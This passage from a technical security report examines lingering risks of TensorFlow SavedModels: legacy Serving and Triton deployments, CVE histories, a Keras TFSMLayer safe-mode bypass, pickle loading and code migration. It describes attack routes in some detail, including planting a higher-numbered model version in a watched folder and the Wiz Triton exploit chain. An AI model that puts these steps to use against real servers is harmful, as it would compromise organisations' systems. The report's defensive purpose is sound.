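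An attacker could exploit this, because the introductory page that announced the deletions gives each lost model's full name and links to its old description, which is enough to make a convincing fake. But only 16 deletions are known, so few people are likely to be looking for these models, and an attacker would probably reach more victims by imitating a popular one.

### Removing a bad model

An advantage of central hosting is that Kaggle can withdraw a harmful model from everyone at once. Deleting it would also stop new downloads through the old tfhub.dev addresses, which now lead to Kaggle. Digregorio and colleagues explain that PyTorch Hub models, by contrast, stay in their publishers' own GitHub repositories, so removing one also involves the publisher or GitHub.

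Deleting a model from Kaggle does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. Suppose a malicious SavedModel stays on Kaggle for ten days and 30 new machines download it each day. Kaggle can prevent further downloads on the eleventh day, but 300 machines may still have the model in their caches. On those machines, tensorflow_hub will load the cached copy without checking whether Kaggle has withdrawn the model.

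## Where do old SavedModels still run, and why do they stay?

Most old SavedModels probably run on organisations' own servers, where TensorFlow Serving or a similar program answers requests from other software. Owners keep them because a working model costs little to run and a lot to replace. Sometimes keeping the model also means keeping old server software. The clearest case is NVIDIA's Triton, whose last release with TensorFlow support has at least 33 known flaws.

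### Servers, pipelines and containers

TensorFlow Serving suits a model that other programs use all day. A shop's website, for example, may request product recommendations from it each time a customer opens a page. The server does not need Python, so a model from 2021 can keep working long after its developers' version of Python is obsolete.

Google still updates TensorFlow Serving, but slowly. Version 2.20.0 came out in early June 2026, almost ten months after TensorFlow 2.20 and three months after TensorFlow 2.21. Its release notes, *tensorflow/serving 2.20.0*, list many small fixes, including one for a Docker startup problem, but no major features. TensorFlow Serving contains its own copy of TensorFlow, so a fix in TensorFlow protects these servers only after Google builds it into a Serving release and the owner installs that release.

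TFX pipelines both produce and use SavedModels. A typical pipeline reads new data, trains a model, compares it with the current one and, if the new model is better, copies it to a folder from which TensorFlow Serving loads it. A company that does this every night may have no SavedModel more than a day old, even if the pipeline dates from 2020. Its own exports keep the format in use, even though it downloads nothing from a hub.

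Many other SavedModels run in containers. A container image is a package that holds a program with the libraries and system files it needs. Cloud providers offer images with TensorFlow installed, so the customer supplies only the model. A customer's stored copy of an image will usually still run after the provider stops patching it.

NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server is similar to TensorFlow Serving but runs models from several frameworks. It loads each framework's models through a plug-in called a backend. A company that has moved to PyTorch can therefore run its new models and a few old SavedModels on the same server.

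### How many are left

None of the available figures measure how many SavedModels are still in use. For example, BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability chain in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server enables complete AI server takeover* (2025) reports that more than 25,000 companies use Triton, but gives no source. Even if the number is right, it includes companies that have never run a TensorFlow model.

Recent container pull counts, like download counts on a hub, miss the long-running servers that matter most here. A pull is counted each time a machine fetches an image, so a server that has run undisturbed since 2021 added one pull that year and none since.

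Package download counts would be more useful by version. Steady downloads of a 2022 version of TensorFlow would show that somebody still builds systems with it. However, people use the same package to train and run models, so downloads don't distinguish the two uses. Companies also often install from an internal copy, which the public count doesn't include.

Internet scans could find TensorFlow Serving on ports 8500 and 8501, which TensorFlow's own examples use. A scan would give only a minimum count, because it cannot reach companies' internal networks, where most prediction servers probably are. Companies' engineering articles also describe these systems, but they can be out of date, because few companies publish another article when they switch a system off.

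Vendors' guides to TensorFlow Serving make it likely that organisations still run SavedModels, but don't show how many. The software packager Bitnami last changed its guide, *Modify the TensorFlow Serving model configuration*, on 18 June 2026. Huawei's *Starting TF Serving* explains how to run the server with the company's Ascend chips. Vendors have little reason to keep instructions for software that none of their customers use, though an old page can also stay online through neglect.

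### How TensorFlow Serving finds a new version

TensorFlow Serving can replace a running model without a restart. The owner gives it a folder to watch, with a numbered subfolder for each version of the model. TensorFlow's tutorial on building the server demonstrates this with a model that reads handwritten digits. The user starts the server with version 1, a deliberately undertrained model with an error rate of 13.1%. To change the model, the user only has to copy version 2 into the folder. When the user runs the test again, the error rate falls to 9.5%.

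In more detail, the server does the following:

1. It checks the watched folder for version numbers at regular intervals.
2. If it finds several versions, it chooses the largest number, unless the owner has configured it differently.
3. It loads that SavedModel. Any initialisation function in the model runs at this point.
4. It sends new requests to the new version and, by default, unloads the old one.

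TensorFlow's configuration guide names the setting for the interval, `file_system_poll_wait_seconds`, but does not give its default. In the tutorial, the server logs a message about the model every second, which suggests that it checks about that often. According to *Package tensorflow.serving*, a reference to the server's settings, a value of zero makes the server check only once. A negative value turns checking off, which is meant for tests.

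Neither the guide nor the tutorial describes a check on who made a new version. Suppose a bank keeps version 1 of its fraud detector in a watched folder, and an intruder gains permission to write there:

```
/models/fraud/
  1/       the bank's model
  1000/    the intruder's altered copy
```

The intruder copies the bank's model, adds an operation that reads or writes a file, and keeps the same signature. Within seconds, the server may load the altered copy as version 1000 and unload version 1. The altered model can give the same answers as the original, so the programs that use it continue to work. The bank's next release, version 2, would have no effect because 1000 is the higher number.

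The intruder may not have to wait for a request. TensorFlow Serving has a warm-up feature that reads recorded requests from the model's assets.extra folder and runs them through a newly loaded model to avoid a slow first response. An intruder who supplies the model can also supply recorded requests that run the harmful function as soon as the server loads the model.

The intruder is limited to file and network operations unless they exploit a separate flaw in the runtime, so whether they can control the whole machine depends on the server's permissions. If the server process can overwrite a startup script, a file operation may be enough to take over the machine. A container with no network access and no writable files would prevent most of this, but the intruder could still change the model's answers, for example so that the fraud detector approves payments from certain accounts.

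The owner can set the server to load one specific version, which makes it ignore folder 1000. But the intruder could instead overwrite the files in that version's folder. The server already has that model in memory, so the change would probably take effect when the server next restarts.

Write access to the server's configuration file is just as dangerous. If the owner has set the server to reread this file regularly (every 60 seconds in TensorFlow's example), the server loads any newly listed models and unloads any that were removed. An intruder who edits the file could make the server load a model from any location it can read. The server also accepts new configurations through a network port, and the guide mentions no login for this. Anyone who can reach that port may be able to choose the model, unless the owner has restricted access another way.

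In practice, several people and programs need to write to a model folder, possibly including the training pipeline, the engineers who maintain it and the system that deploys software. An intruder who takes over any of them can reach the server.

### Why owners keep old models

A SavedModel runs without the Python code that produced it, so a company may not notice when that code goes missing. The engineer who wrote it may leave, or somebody may delete the old repository. The training data may be gone too, especially if privacy rules required the company to delete customers' records. If the code is lost, engineers can still read the weights and the graph, but they would have to work out the model's design from thousands of low-level operations. They also could not retrain the model or test a replacement properly without the data.

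A model that uses custom operations depends on compiled programs, usually built for one version of TensorFlow, which the owner has to rebuild before moving to another. Google's own add-ons can also be incompatible with newer versions. The notes for *TFX 1.21.0 Release*, from mid-June 2026, describe TensorFlow Text, TensorFlow Ranking, TensorFlow Decision Forests and TensorFlow.js as "outdated/incompatible". TFX no longer installs them, so that it can work with TensorFlow 2.21. Three months earlier, Google had promised to maintain ten projects, including TensorFlow Text. A team can install TensorFlow Text separately but has to find versions that work together, so it is easier to leave the old pipeline as it is.

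Testing a replacement can cost more than building it. Two runtimes may round numbers slightly differently, so that the same weights give a payment a fraud score of 0.899999 in one and 0.900001 in the other. A bank that blocks payments scoring above 0.9 would block this one only with the second runtime. Such cases should be rare, but even if the engineers are sure that they don't matter, the bank's risk department may want months of comparisons before it approves the change. A hospital would have similar reasons to leave an approved diagnostic model alone.

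Old Python versions and old hardware also make upgrading harder. TFX 1.21.0 supports TensorFlow 2.21 on Python 3.10 and 3.11, but Python's developers planned to end security fixes for 3.10 in October 2026, so a team that has just moved its pipeline to 3.10 already needs to move again. TensorFlow Serving users avoid the Python problem on the server, but their GPUs can become too old for new releases. In Serving 2.20.0, Google removed one of the oldest GPU types from a build configuration to match TensorFlow.

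In May 2026, NVIDIA also removed the V100, once a standard GPU for machine learning, from the supported list for version 8 of its infrastructure software, according to its *End of Life Notices*. Version 7 still supports the card. A company with working V100s can buy new cards or stay on version 7, and it has little reason to spend the money if its SavedModel already runs well.

The security benefit of replacing a model may look small beside the cost. Suppose a migration costs $60,000, the old system costs $5,000 a year more to maintain than a new one, and the company needs the model for another four years. The migration saves $20,000 in maintenance, so better security has to justify the other $40,000. If a break-in would cost $1 million and the migration would remove the danger entirely, it pays for itself only if the chance of a break-in over those four years is above 4%. Few companies can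 estimate this chance. A team with a limited budget is likely to spend it on something else, and the migration will probably become more expensive as fewer engineers know TensorFlow.

### The Triton case

Release 25.02 was the last version of NVIDIA's Triton to include TensorFlow. NVIDIA announced in *Triton Inference Server Release 25.03* (March 2025) that it had deprecated the TensorFlow backend. It also withdrew a version of the container made for TensorFlow 2. Newer Triton releases from NVIDIA no longer load SavedModels.

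This has caused problems at Open Data Hub, an open-source machine-learning platform linked to a commercial Red Hat product. TensorFlow and Keras models failed to load on Triton 26 because the server could not find the TensorFlow backend. On 31 March 2026, rpancham (2026) proposed in *fix(triton): Update default image to 25.02 for TensorFlow backend support* that the platform run its Triton tests on version 25.02. That version was somewhat newer than the tests' previous setting, 24.10, but already a year old. An automated reviewer advised the project to scan the image for known vulnerabilities.

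The proposal shows the choice that an owner of these models faces, which is to keep the old version of Triton that the models need or move to a newer one in which NVIDIA has fixed flaws. It is a single example from a test suite, which doesn't serve customers, so it can't show how many companies run Triton 25.02.

#### Flaws fixed after 25.02

In August 2025, NVIDIA disclosed 17 flaws in Triton. All 17 affect version 25.02, according to the version ranges BeyondMachines lists. NVIDIA fixed six of them in 25.05, two in 25.06 and nine in 25.07.

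*Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, a report by the security company Wiz, describes how an attacker could combine three flaws in Triton to take over a server without logging in. The attacker first sends an oversized request to the Python backend, the plug-in that runs models written as Python programs. The resulting error message includes the name of a private area of memory. The attacker then gives this name to a Triton feature that lets users share memory with the server. Triton does not check whether the memory belongs to the user, so the attacker can read and change the backend's private data. By corrupting that data and sending false messages to the backend, the attacker can run code on the server. The three flaws score 8.1, 7.5 and 5.9 on the usual severity scale of 0 to 10, so none counts as critical on its own.

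A server that runs only SavedModels might escape this attack because it doesn't need the Python backend, but it would still be exposed to some of the others. An attacker can exploit two of the remaining flaws, scored 9.8 and 9.1, using only crafted web requests, and Triton accepts web requests for every kind of model. The flaw scored 9.1 could give the attacker a command line on the server.

More flaws followed. The affected versions in each of these groups also include 25.02:

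- September 2025: four flaws, including one in the Python backend that allows an attacker to run code remotely. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* gives 25.08 as the fixed version for three of them and 25.07 for the fourth. The UAE Cyber Security Council warned that all earlier versions were affected.
- April 2026: five flaws, fixed in 26.02. Four have a "high" rating and let an attacker crash the server, according to heise's *AI Tools*.
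- May 2026: a way around Triton's authentication, with a score of 9.8. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026), the official record, lists all versions before 26.03 as affected and code execution as a possible result.
- July 2026: a flaw in the handling of highly compressed data, which can crash the server. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24264* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, covers versions up to and including 26.03.
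- August 2026: five flaws, one of them critical. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) gives 26.06 as the fixed version.
- September 2026: an unstated number of flaws in versions up to 26.06, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026). The August fix was therefore out of date within about three weeks.

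Excluding the September 2026 group, the total is 33 flaws. *Triton Inference Server*, an online list of the program's CVEs, includes another 22 from September 2025 to July 2026 but does not give their affected versions. Many of these probably affect 25.02 too, because the version ranges NVIDIA gives usually start with the earliest versions.

The total may overstate the danger. Many of the flaws only let an attacker crash the server, and some affect parts that a particular owner may not use. A range that covers all earlier versions may include releases that NVIDIA never tested, so a few of the flaws may not exist in 25.02. No exploitation of the May 2026 authentication flaw was known when MITRE published its record, and heise reported no signs of attacks through the April group of flaws.

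Still, an owner of 25.02 cannot remove these flaws through a normal update. The fix given in the advisories is to install a newer release, and none of them mentions a backport to 25.02. The flaws are unrelated to the SavedModel format, but even a harmless SavedModel can leave a company exposed by keeping it on an old server. Any other models on that server are exposed too.

#### Building the backend from source

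The owner can still use SavedModels on a newer Triton by compiling the TensorFlow backend from source and installing it in the server's backends folder, as the release notes *triton-inference-server/server v2.56.0* explain. The server would then have NVIDIA's latest fixes, but the owner would be responsible for the backend and its copy of TensorFlow.

Building the TensorFlow backend for a recent Triton release may take a good deal of work, because an owner may have to adapt code from early 2025 to a server that NVIDIA has changed many times since. In July 2025, the newest entry in ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / triton-inference-server/tensorflow_backend issues and pull requests* was about six months old and only updated the project after release 25.01. rpancham's proposal included instructions for building the backend for Triton 26.02, but the automated reviewer objected that the backend's repository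 had no branch with that number.

Old GPUs can rule out this option. Triton 25.03 requires NVIDIA's Turing generation or later, which excludes the V100, so a company with V100s could build the backend and still be unable to use its GPUs.

### When container support ends

NVIDIA also used to supply customers of its paid AI Enterprise software with containers, separate from Triton, that included its own optimised build of TensorFlow 2. The last supported version was 24.08. These customers received their final monthly security update in June 2025, and support ended in July. NVIDIA now tells remaining users to move immediately to a supported framework and suggests JAX with Keras. It will provide no more fixes, including patches for CVEs.

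Amazon and Google set their own end dates for the TensorFlow images on their cloud services. The dates differ by TensorFlow version, so an owner needs to look up the date for the exact image in use. Google's promise to maintain TensorFlow does not extend these dates, because a fix in TensorFlow reaches a container only if the provider builds a new image and the customer switches to it.

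## Does a switch to Keras 3, JAX or PyTorch end the exposure?

A switch ends the exposure only if the organisation stops loading SavedModels and does not adopt another format that can run untrusted code. Keras 3 can still load a SavedModel as part of a Keras model. JAX developers can export their models as SavedModels, and must do so to use TensorFlow Serving. PyTorch users seldom need SavedModels, but loading a malicious pickle file without restrictions can do more damage than loading a malicious SavedModel.

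### Old SavedModels in Keras 3

In Keras 2, developers could open a SavedModel with `load_model()`. *Migrating Keras 2 code to multi-backend Keras 3* (Sreepathihalli, 2023) explains that the Keras 3 version accepts only .keras files and the older H5 format. Given a SavedModel, it raises an error that suggests using the `TFSMLayer` class instead.

Keras models consist of layers, each of which processes numbers and passes its results to the next. TFSMLayer loads a SavedModel and makes one of its functions usable as a layer. According to Keras' *Tensorflow SavedModel layer*, this layer keeps none of the original model's internal structure or custom methods. Developers can still train its weights, but they can't rearrange its parts as they could with ordinary Keras layers. TensorFlow still runs the old graph, including any file or network operations in it.

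TFSMLayer works with any SavedModel, including those from TensorFlow Hub, so a team can move all its code to Keras 3 and still download SavedModels from strangers.

Keras 3 can also still produce SavedModels. Its `save()` method no longer writes them, but Sreepathihalli directs users who need one for TensorFlow Serving or TensorFlow Lite to `export()`. A team that follows this advice builds its models differently, but its servers still load SavedModels.

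### CVE-2026-1462

A .keras file is an archive that holds a model's weights and a text description of its layers. Some layers can contain Python code, so Keras opens these files by default in safe mode, which is supposed to refuse anything that could run the supplier's code. Until January 2026, safe mode did not cover TFSMLayer.

NVD's *CVE-2026-1462 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attributes the flaw to a lack of validation when Keras rebuilds the layer from its description. An attack could go like this:

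1. The attacker builds a SavedModel with a harmful operation and puts it somewhere the victim's machine can read.
2. The attacker makes a Keras model with a TFSMLayer that points to this SavedModel, and saves the Keras model as a .keras file.
3. The victim opens the .keras file with safe mode on. Keras creates the layer, and TensorFlow loads the SavedModel.
4. The victim uses the Keras model for a prediction, and the attacker's graph runs with the victim's permissions.

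In simplified form, the relevant part of the .keras file would look like this:

```
"class_name": "TFSMLayer",
"config": {
  "filepath": "downloads/flower_model/helper",
  "call_endpoint": "serve"
}
```

According to NVD, the attacker's code runs during prediction. But if the SavedModel has an initialisation function, part of the graph might already run in step 3.

The .keras file contains only the path, so the attacker also has to get the SavedModel to the victim. This need not be difficult, because a model repository can hold both the .keras file and the SavedModel folder, and a user who downloads the whole repository gets both. A path to a shared drive might also work.

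#### Severity and affected versions

GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, lists severity scores of 8.8 out of 10 from Huntr, the bug-reporting platform that registered the flaw, and 7.8 from Red Hat, whose OpenShift AI product includes Keras. The scores differ only because Huntr treats the attack as coming over a network and Red Hat treats it as local. Both assume that the victim has to do something, such as open the file.

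The databases also disagree about which versions are affected:

- GCVE's *GHSA-4F3F-G24H-FR8M* (2026), a copy of GitHub's advisory, lists every version below 3.13.2.
- Aikido (2026), a security company, lists versions 3.0.0 to 3.13.1.
- OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, lists only 3.13.0.

Aikido's range is probably the most accurate, because TFSMLayer was already part of Keras 3 in 2023. But it wrongly includes 3.12.1. NewReleases' *pypi keras 3.12.1* shows that Keras's developers backported the fix to that version. These differences matter to companies that check their software automatically, because a tool that uses OSV's list would miss the flaw in Keras 3.10, and one that uses GitHub's would raise a false alarm about 3.12.1.

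#### The fix

Keras's developers fixed the flaw in version 3.13.2, released at the end of January 2026. The CVE record followed about ten weeks later, on 13 April, so a company that relied only on CVE records would have had no warning until then, though Aikido had listed the flaw on 9 February. Red Hat received its report on the day the record came out and by mid-July had issued updates for two versions of OpenShift AI. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1462* offers no workaround for customers who could not update, because none met the company's standards for ease of use and stability.

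Attacks seem unlikely so far. A demonstration of the exploit exists, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA judged that attackers could not easily automate it. A statistical forecast from 26 October, shown on GCVE, put the chance of exploitation over the following 30 days at about 0.4%.

In the fixed versions, loading a .keras file that contains a TFSMLayer causes an error unless the user turns off safe mode, either for that file or for the whole program. Teams with a legitimate TFSMLayer in their model have to turn it off, which also removes the protection against other dangerous layers in the same file. The new check applies when Keras rebuilds the layer from a saved description, but a developer who creates a TFSMLayer directly in Python still loads the SavedModel without a safe-mode check.

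According to TensorFlow's current reference page for `tf.keras.layers.TFSMLayer`, safe mode blocks the class because external SavedModels may contain "attacker-controlled executable graph code". Keras's own page for the class explains how to use it but gives no security warning.

The flaw brought SavedModel's risk to the newer .keras format. A company could have banned SavedModel downloads, switched to .keras files as TensorFlow's developers recommend, kept safe mode on and still run a stranger's graph. Its staff might not have looked for a SavedModel, because they were opening a .keras file.

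#### Other flaws in Keras 3

Keras 3 has had loading flaws that do not involve SavedModels. OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025) describes how an earlier safe-mode fix could be bypassed in versions 3.0.0 to 3.10.0. In July 2026, Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026) described another flaw, in version 3.14.0, involving the Lambda layer, which can store compiled Python code. When a program rebuilt such a layer outside the normal loading function, Keras treated an unset safe-mode setting as if the user had turned safe mode off. Corgea, a security company, reports that version 3.15.0 fixed this flaw.

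The Lambda flaw lets an attacker run arbitrary Python code, while a SavedModel's graph can only use TensorFlow's operations. But Keras's developers treat such flaws as bugs and fix them, and no update will stop a SavedModel from using a file operation. A user who keeps Keras 3 up to date and safe mode on is therefore better protected than one who loads SavedModels directly.

### JAX models that ship as SavedModels

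A trained JAX model does not have to be converted to SavedModel. Google's hands-on lesson *Export and serve a trained JAX model* prepares one small trained language model for use in four ways.

In the simplest approach, a Python server runs the model's original code and compiles it when the first request arrives. The developer can also compile it beforehand to avoid a slow first response. Either way, the server uses the organisation's own source code and a checkpoint, a file of trained weights. The lesson's checkpoint comes from Orbax, a set of tools for saving JAX models, and stores the weights without the code that defines the model.

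The remaining two methods produce a file that works without the original code. A feature called jax.export saves the computation in StableHLO, a language for describing numerical programs independently of the hardware. Another JAX program can load the result without TensorFlow. The other method is jax2tf, which produces a SavedModel in these steps:

1. The developer wraps the trained model in a function that already contains the weights, so that only the input is missing.
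2. jax2tf translates this function into StableHLO and embeds it in a TensorFlow graph.
3. TensorFlow saves the graph as a SavedModel, in a numbered folder of the kind that TensorFlow Serving expects.

Google recommends jax2tf for organisations that already use TensorFlow Serving or TFX. Although Google calls jax2tf the standard route from JAX to TensorFlow, it is still in the experimental part of JAX.

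Orbax also has an export tool, *ExportManager*, which developers can set to write either a SavedModel or Orbax's own format. Orbax's guide *Checkpointing and Exporting JAX Models* ends with an export to SavedModel. The export package is labelled beta and requires TensorFlow.

Developers who use Keras 3 with JAX can also export SavedModels. Keras's export method works with either a TensorFlow or a JAX backend, according to R Documentation's *Create a TF SavedModel artifact for inference (e.g. via TF-Serving)*, a manual page for R users.

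Suppose a company replaces 20 old TensorFlow models with 20 new JAX models and exports them all through jax2tf. It may no longer download any SavedModels, but it still has 20 installed. The company knows where the new graphs came from, which is an improvement if the old ones came from a hub. But its servers are no safer from an intruder who can write to the model folder, and it still has to install security fixes for TensorFlow.

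An exported JAX model may be somewhat harder to inspect, because much of the computation is in the embedded StableHLO. A tool that lists only TensorFlow operations would not show what the StableHLO does. It would still show any file operations the supplier added to the surrounding TensorFlow graph.

A company can avoid SavedModels by using jax.export or by running its JAX code directly. The format behind jax.export is still under development, and NewReleases' *github jax-ml/jax jax-v0.10.0* lists a new version that stores repeated information more efficiently. An exported file is still a program, so users should be careful with one from a stranger. But the program is written in StableHLO, which mainly describes mathematical operations such as multiplying matrices and reshaping arrays, and has no ordinary operation for opening a file. StableHLO can call other code that the runtime provides,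 so its safety depends partly on the runtime.

Google's JAX software also includes vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. vLLM normally loads weights from safetensors files and takes the model's design from its own code, so a company that uses it has little need for SavedModels.

### PyTorch formats

A company that moves to PyTorch and retires its old models can stop loading SavedModels. Whether that makes it safer depends on which PyTorch files it loads and how it loads them.

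#### Pickle

A pickle file can be more dangerous than a SavedModel because it can call Python's own functions as soon as it loads, including one that runs any command on the computer. A SavedModel's graph can use only the operations that TensorFlow provides, so an attacker can usually gain full control of the machine only indirectly.

In January 2025, PyTorch 2.6 made weights-only loading the default for `torch.load`. In this restricted mode, the function stops with an error if a file requires anything beyond a short list of approved types. Users previously had to turn the mode on themselves.

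The restriction does not protect everyone. Companies on older versions still have the old default. Users of newer versions can turn the restriction off with `weights_only=False`, and they have a reason to when a legitimate old file fails to load. The restricted mode has also had a serious flaw, CVE-2025-32434, which let a crafted file run code in versions up to 2.5.1 even with the restriction on. Version 2.6 also fixed this.

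Other software can turn the restriction off without the user's knowledge. HiddenLayer's *Unsafe deserialization function leads to code execution when loading a Keras model* (2025) describes a case in Keras 3.11.0 to 3.11.2. Keras can include PyTorch code in a model, and these versions stored it as text inside the model's description. When Keras rebuilt the model, it turned the text back into a pickle and loaded it with the restriction off. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. As with TFSMLayer, opening a Keras file could run code from a different format.

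#### Safetensors

A safetensors file contains no program, but the software that reads it could still have a flaw. An attacker could also manipulate the weights, which no change of format would prevent.

For common designs, the separate code that defines the model can come from a library such as Transformers, so the user does not have to trust code from the publisher. But some publishers use their own designs and supply Python files with the weights. Running those files gives the publisher more power than running a SavedModel would.

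The main formats compare as follows:

| Format | What the file stores | What a malicious file can do |
|---|---|---|
| SavedModel | Graph and weights | Use TensorFlow's file and network operations |
| .keras, safe mode on | Description of layers, and weights | Nothing by design, though several flaws have let code run |
| .keras, safe mode off | The same | Run Python code or load an outside SavedModel |
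| jax.export | StableHLO program, often with weights | Run mainly mathematical operations |
| Pickle, unrestricted | Instructions for rebuilding objects | Run any Python code during loading |
| Pickle, weights-only | The same | Nothing by design, though a flaw let code run before version 2.6 |
| Safetensors | Weights and their description | Nothing by design |

A company lowers its risk most clearly by replacing downloaded SavedModels with safetensors files and using model code from a source it trusts. If it downloads pickle files from unknown publishers and loads them without restrictions, it is probably worse off. The format matters much less for a model the company trained itself and keeps in well-protected storage, because no stranger supplied the file.

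The switch also improves security only once the company removes the old model. A bank that compares its new PyTorch fraud detector with the old SavedModel for six months has to maintain both, and an intruder can attack either one.

### Converting a suspect model

Some companies will want to convert an old SavedModel instead of building a new model. This is risky if they don't trust the file, because conversion can run the graph they want to get rid of.

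A converter has to read the model's graph, commonly by having TensorFlow load it. As with any other load, this may run an initialisation function. Many converters also simplify the graph by calculating in advance any result that never changes. If the graph reads a file with a fixed name, the converter could in principle read that file during this step. A converter can avoid loading the model by reading saved_model.pb purely as data, but then its developers have to reproduce much of what TensorFlow's loader does.

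The danger is greater when engineers test the new model. The obvious test is to give the old and new models the same inputs and compare their outputs. This runs the suspect graph in full, including any harmful operation that runs only during prediction.

Engineers may also need an old version of TensorFlow. In *C1W2_Ungraded_Lab Can not load the savedModel with new TF version applying Keras3*, a question on a course forum, a user could not open three SavedModels in Keras 3. The user's script installed TensorFlow 2.10, released in 2022, and tried to convert the models to .keras and H5 files, but neither conversion worked. Anyone who does this with an untrusted model is also exposed to the flaws that TensorFlow's developers have fixed since 2.10.

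Models are often converted on machines with access that an attacker would want. Corgea lists automated jobs that convert or re-save other people's Keras models among the uses exposed to the Lambda flaw. It warns that malicious code would run in a process that already holds access tokens and can reach files. A job that converts SavedModels would carry a similar risk. An engineer's machine that converts models may be a much more attractive target than a prediction server that runs them in a locked-down container.

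A successful conversion is weak evidence that the original was safe. ONNX has no standard operation for writing a file, so a converter would probably reject a graph that contains one or leave that operation out. The resulting ONNX file might be harmless even if operations in the SavedModel had already stolen a password during the conversion. TFSMLayer keeps the harmful operation because it only wraps the old graph in a Keras layer.

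Engineers who know the model's design can avoid running the graph by taking only the weights. TensorFlow can read the variables folder separately from the graph, so they can rewrite the model in PyTorch or JAX and copy the weights into it. A crafted variables file might still exploit a flaw in the software that reads it, but no file operation in the graph would run. This method does not work when nobody remembers the design, which is often true of the model the company most wants to convert.

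The concern is smaller for a SavedModel that a company has run for years. Any harmful operations in its graph have already had many chances to run, so one more run adds little risk, provided the conversion machine has no more access than the server did.

### Google's migration system

Google has thousands of TensorFlow models to move to JAX. Gronbach estimates that doing this by hand would take hundreds of years of expert engineers' time, so Google built a system of AI agents to do it. The system translates the source code that defines and trains a model, but it doesn't convert stored SavedModels.

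#### How it works

The system divides the work among three agents, all of which used Google's Gemini 3 Pro model in the experiments:

- The planner works out what has to move and in what order. It uses an ordinary code-analysis tool to find every file on which the model depends, then writes a plan that starts with the parts that depend on nothing else.
- The orchestrator groups the plan's steps into manageable tasks and passes them on one at a time. If a task fails, it decides whether to retry, skip it or stop.
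- The coder writes the JAX code, builds it and runs tests. When it reports that it has finished, the system asks it to check its work again.

The agents also receive written instructions called playbooks. Some cover small differences between the frameworks that could change a model's results. For example, the batch normalisation layer has different default settings in TensorFlow and JAX. Another kind of playbook covers a particular team's habits. Gemini wrote the one for YouTube under human supervision, using two models that engineers had already moved by hand.

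#### Results

Google tested the system on six other YouTube models. For each, engineers wrote a checklist of features the JAX version should have, such as a certain type of layer or a way of weighting errors. Another AI agent then scored the JAX code against the checklist without seeing the original. The researchers repeated each migration more than ten times.

The full system scored between 0.59 and 0.95 on the six models and averaged 0.78. A single agent without the planner, orchestrator or special playbooks averaged 0.40. The gap was largest for complex models. On the one with about 250 layers, the full system scored 0.65 and the single agent 0.09. The single agent usually got the overall design right but often left out how the model measures its errors during training.

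These scores measure how complete the code is, so a model with a perfect score could still give wrong answers. *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* (Rogers and Ranganathan, 2026) describes an additional check in which the system searches for the input that produces the largest difference between a TensorFlow layer and its JAX replacement. This test is stricter, but it runs the old TensorFlow code, which is reasonable for Google's own models but would be dangerous for a model from a stranger.

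The speed-up figures come from only two models that engineers had also moved by hand:

| Model | By hand | With the system, including human review and fixes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 15 layers | 16 hours | 2 hours | 8 times |
| About 250 layers | 32 hours | 5 hours | 6.4 times |

The comparison may understate the benefit, because the system wrote tests and the engineers working by hand did not. On small open-source models, experts estimated a speed-up of only 1.7 times, since reading the AI's code took up much of the time saved. Rogers and Ranganathan also write that work that used to take several months now takes a few weeks. The two measured cases were far smaller than such projects, so they only weakly support this claim. Many of the migrated models were not yet in use when Gronbach reported the results, and subtle errors may appear only later.

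#### What it means for old SavedModels

Google's system could help owners who still have their source code, because AI can greatly reduce the work of rewriting a model. Google also set out to handle custom operations, which keep some companies on old versions of TensorFlow. These operations rarely have a direct equivalent in JAX, so somebody has to rewrite them from simpler steps. Other companies would have to adapt the approach, because Google's agents rely on its internal code repository and tools.

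The times measured for the system end when its JAX code is ready to train and matches the quality of a manual migration. To replace a running SavedModel, the owner still has to train the new model or transfer the old weights, then test and deploy the result. Gronbach notes that transferring weights and setting up the two frameworks for an exact comparison can be as difficult as the migration itself.

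An owner who has lost the source code cannot use this method, because the agents would have nothing to translate. Someone would first need to reconstruct the model from its graph, and the SavedModel would have to stay in service until then.

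## Has TensorFlow become safer, or are fewer flaws being reported?

The number of published TensorFlow flaws has fallen from 201 in 2021 to between one and three a year, but this is weak evidence that the software has become safer. The number probably fell mainly because Google stopped counting most memory errors as vulnerabilities. Google has also stopped patching older versions, so organisations that use them get no fixes from Google, even for flaws it still counts as vulnerabilities.

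stack.watch's *Google Tensorflow*, a page that tracks CVEs by product, gives these yearly figures:

| Year | CVEs published | Average severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 | 9.3 |
| 2020 | 35 | 6.6 |
| 2021 | 201 | 6.6 |
| 2022 | 164 | 7.2 |
| 2023 | 22 | 7.8 |
| 2024 | 1 | 7.5 |
| 2025 | 2 | 7.0 |
| 2026 (to April) | 0 | – |

The records stopped suddenly, which the yearly totals don't show. Of the 22 records for 2023, 21 appeared between 25 and 27 March, and the other probably isn't a TensorFlow flaw. A good explanation has to account for this stop in spring 2023 as well as the milder fall from 201 to 164 the year before.

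### Recounting the recent years

Vulnerability trackers sometimes list a flaw under the wrong product. CVE-2023-5245, a record from 2023, concerns a Java function that unpacks a zipped SavedModel without checking where the files will go, so a crafted archive can create files elsewhere on the machine. The flaw is a serious danger to anyone who uses the function, but the function appears to belong to a separate Java library, and updating TensorFlow would not fix it.

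vuln.today's *Tensorflow* lists six records for 2025 and 2026, two of which are misplaced. One is a flaw in FFmpeg, a program for processing video, and the other is in Hugging Face's Transformers. Similarly, OSV's *AZL-74153* (2026) lists a flaw against the tensorflow package in Microsoft's Azure Linux, but the faulty code is in urllib3, a library for web requests. Azure Linux users do need to update the package, so the warning is useful to them. It says nothing about the quality of TensorFlow's own code.

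Vulnerability trackers also omit some flaws. Wiz's *CVE-2026-2492* (2026) lists two from September 2025 under the same TensorFlow product label, but stack.watch counts only one of them. Stack.watch also shows none for 2026, although NVD's *CVE-2026-2492 Detail* (2026) dates from 20 February. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package* had no entries for 2025 or 2026 as late as August.

A recount from the individual records gives the following list for 2024 onwards:

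| Record | Published | Software | Problem |
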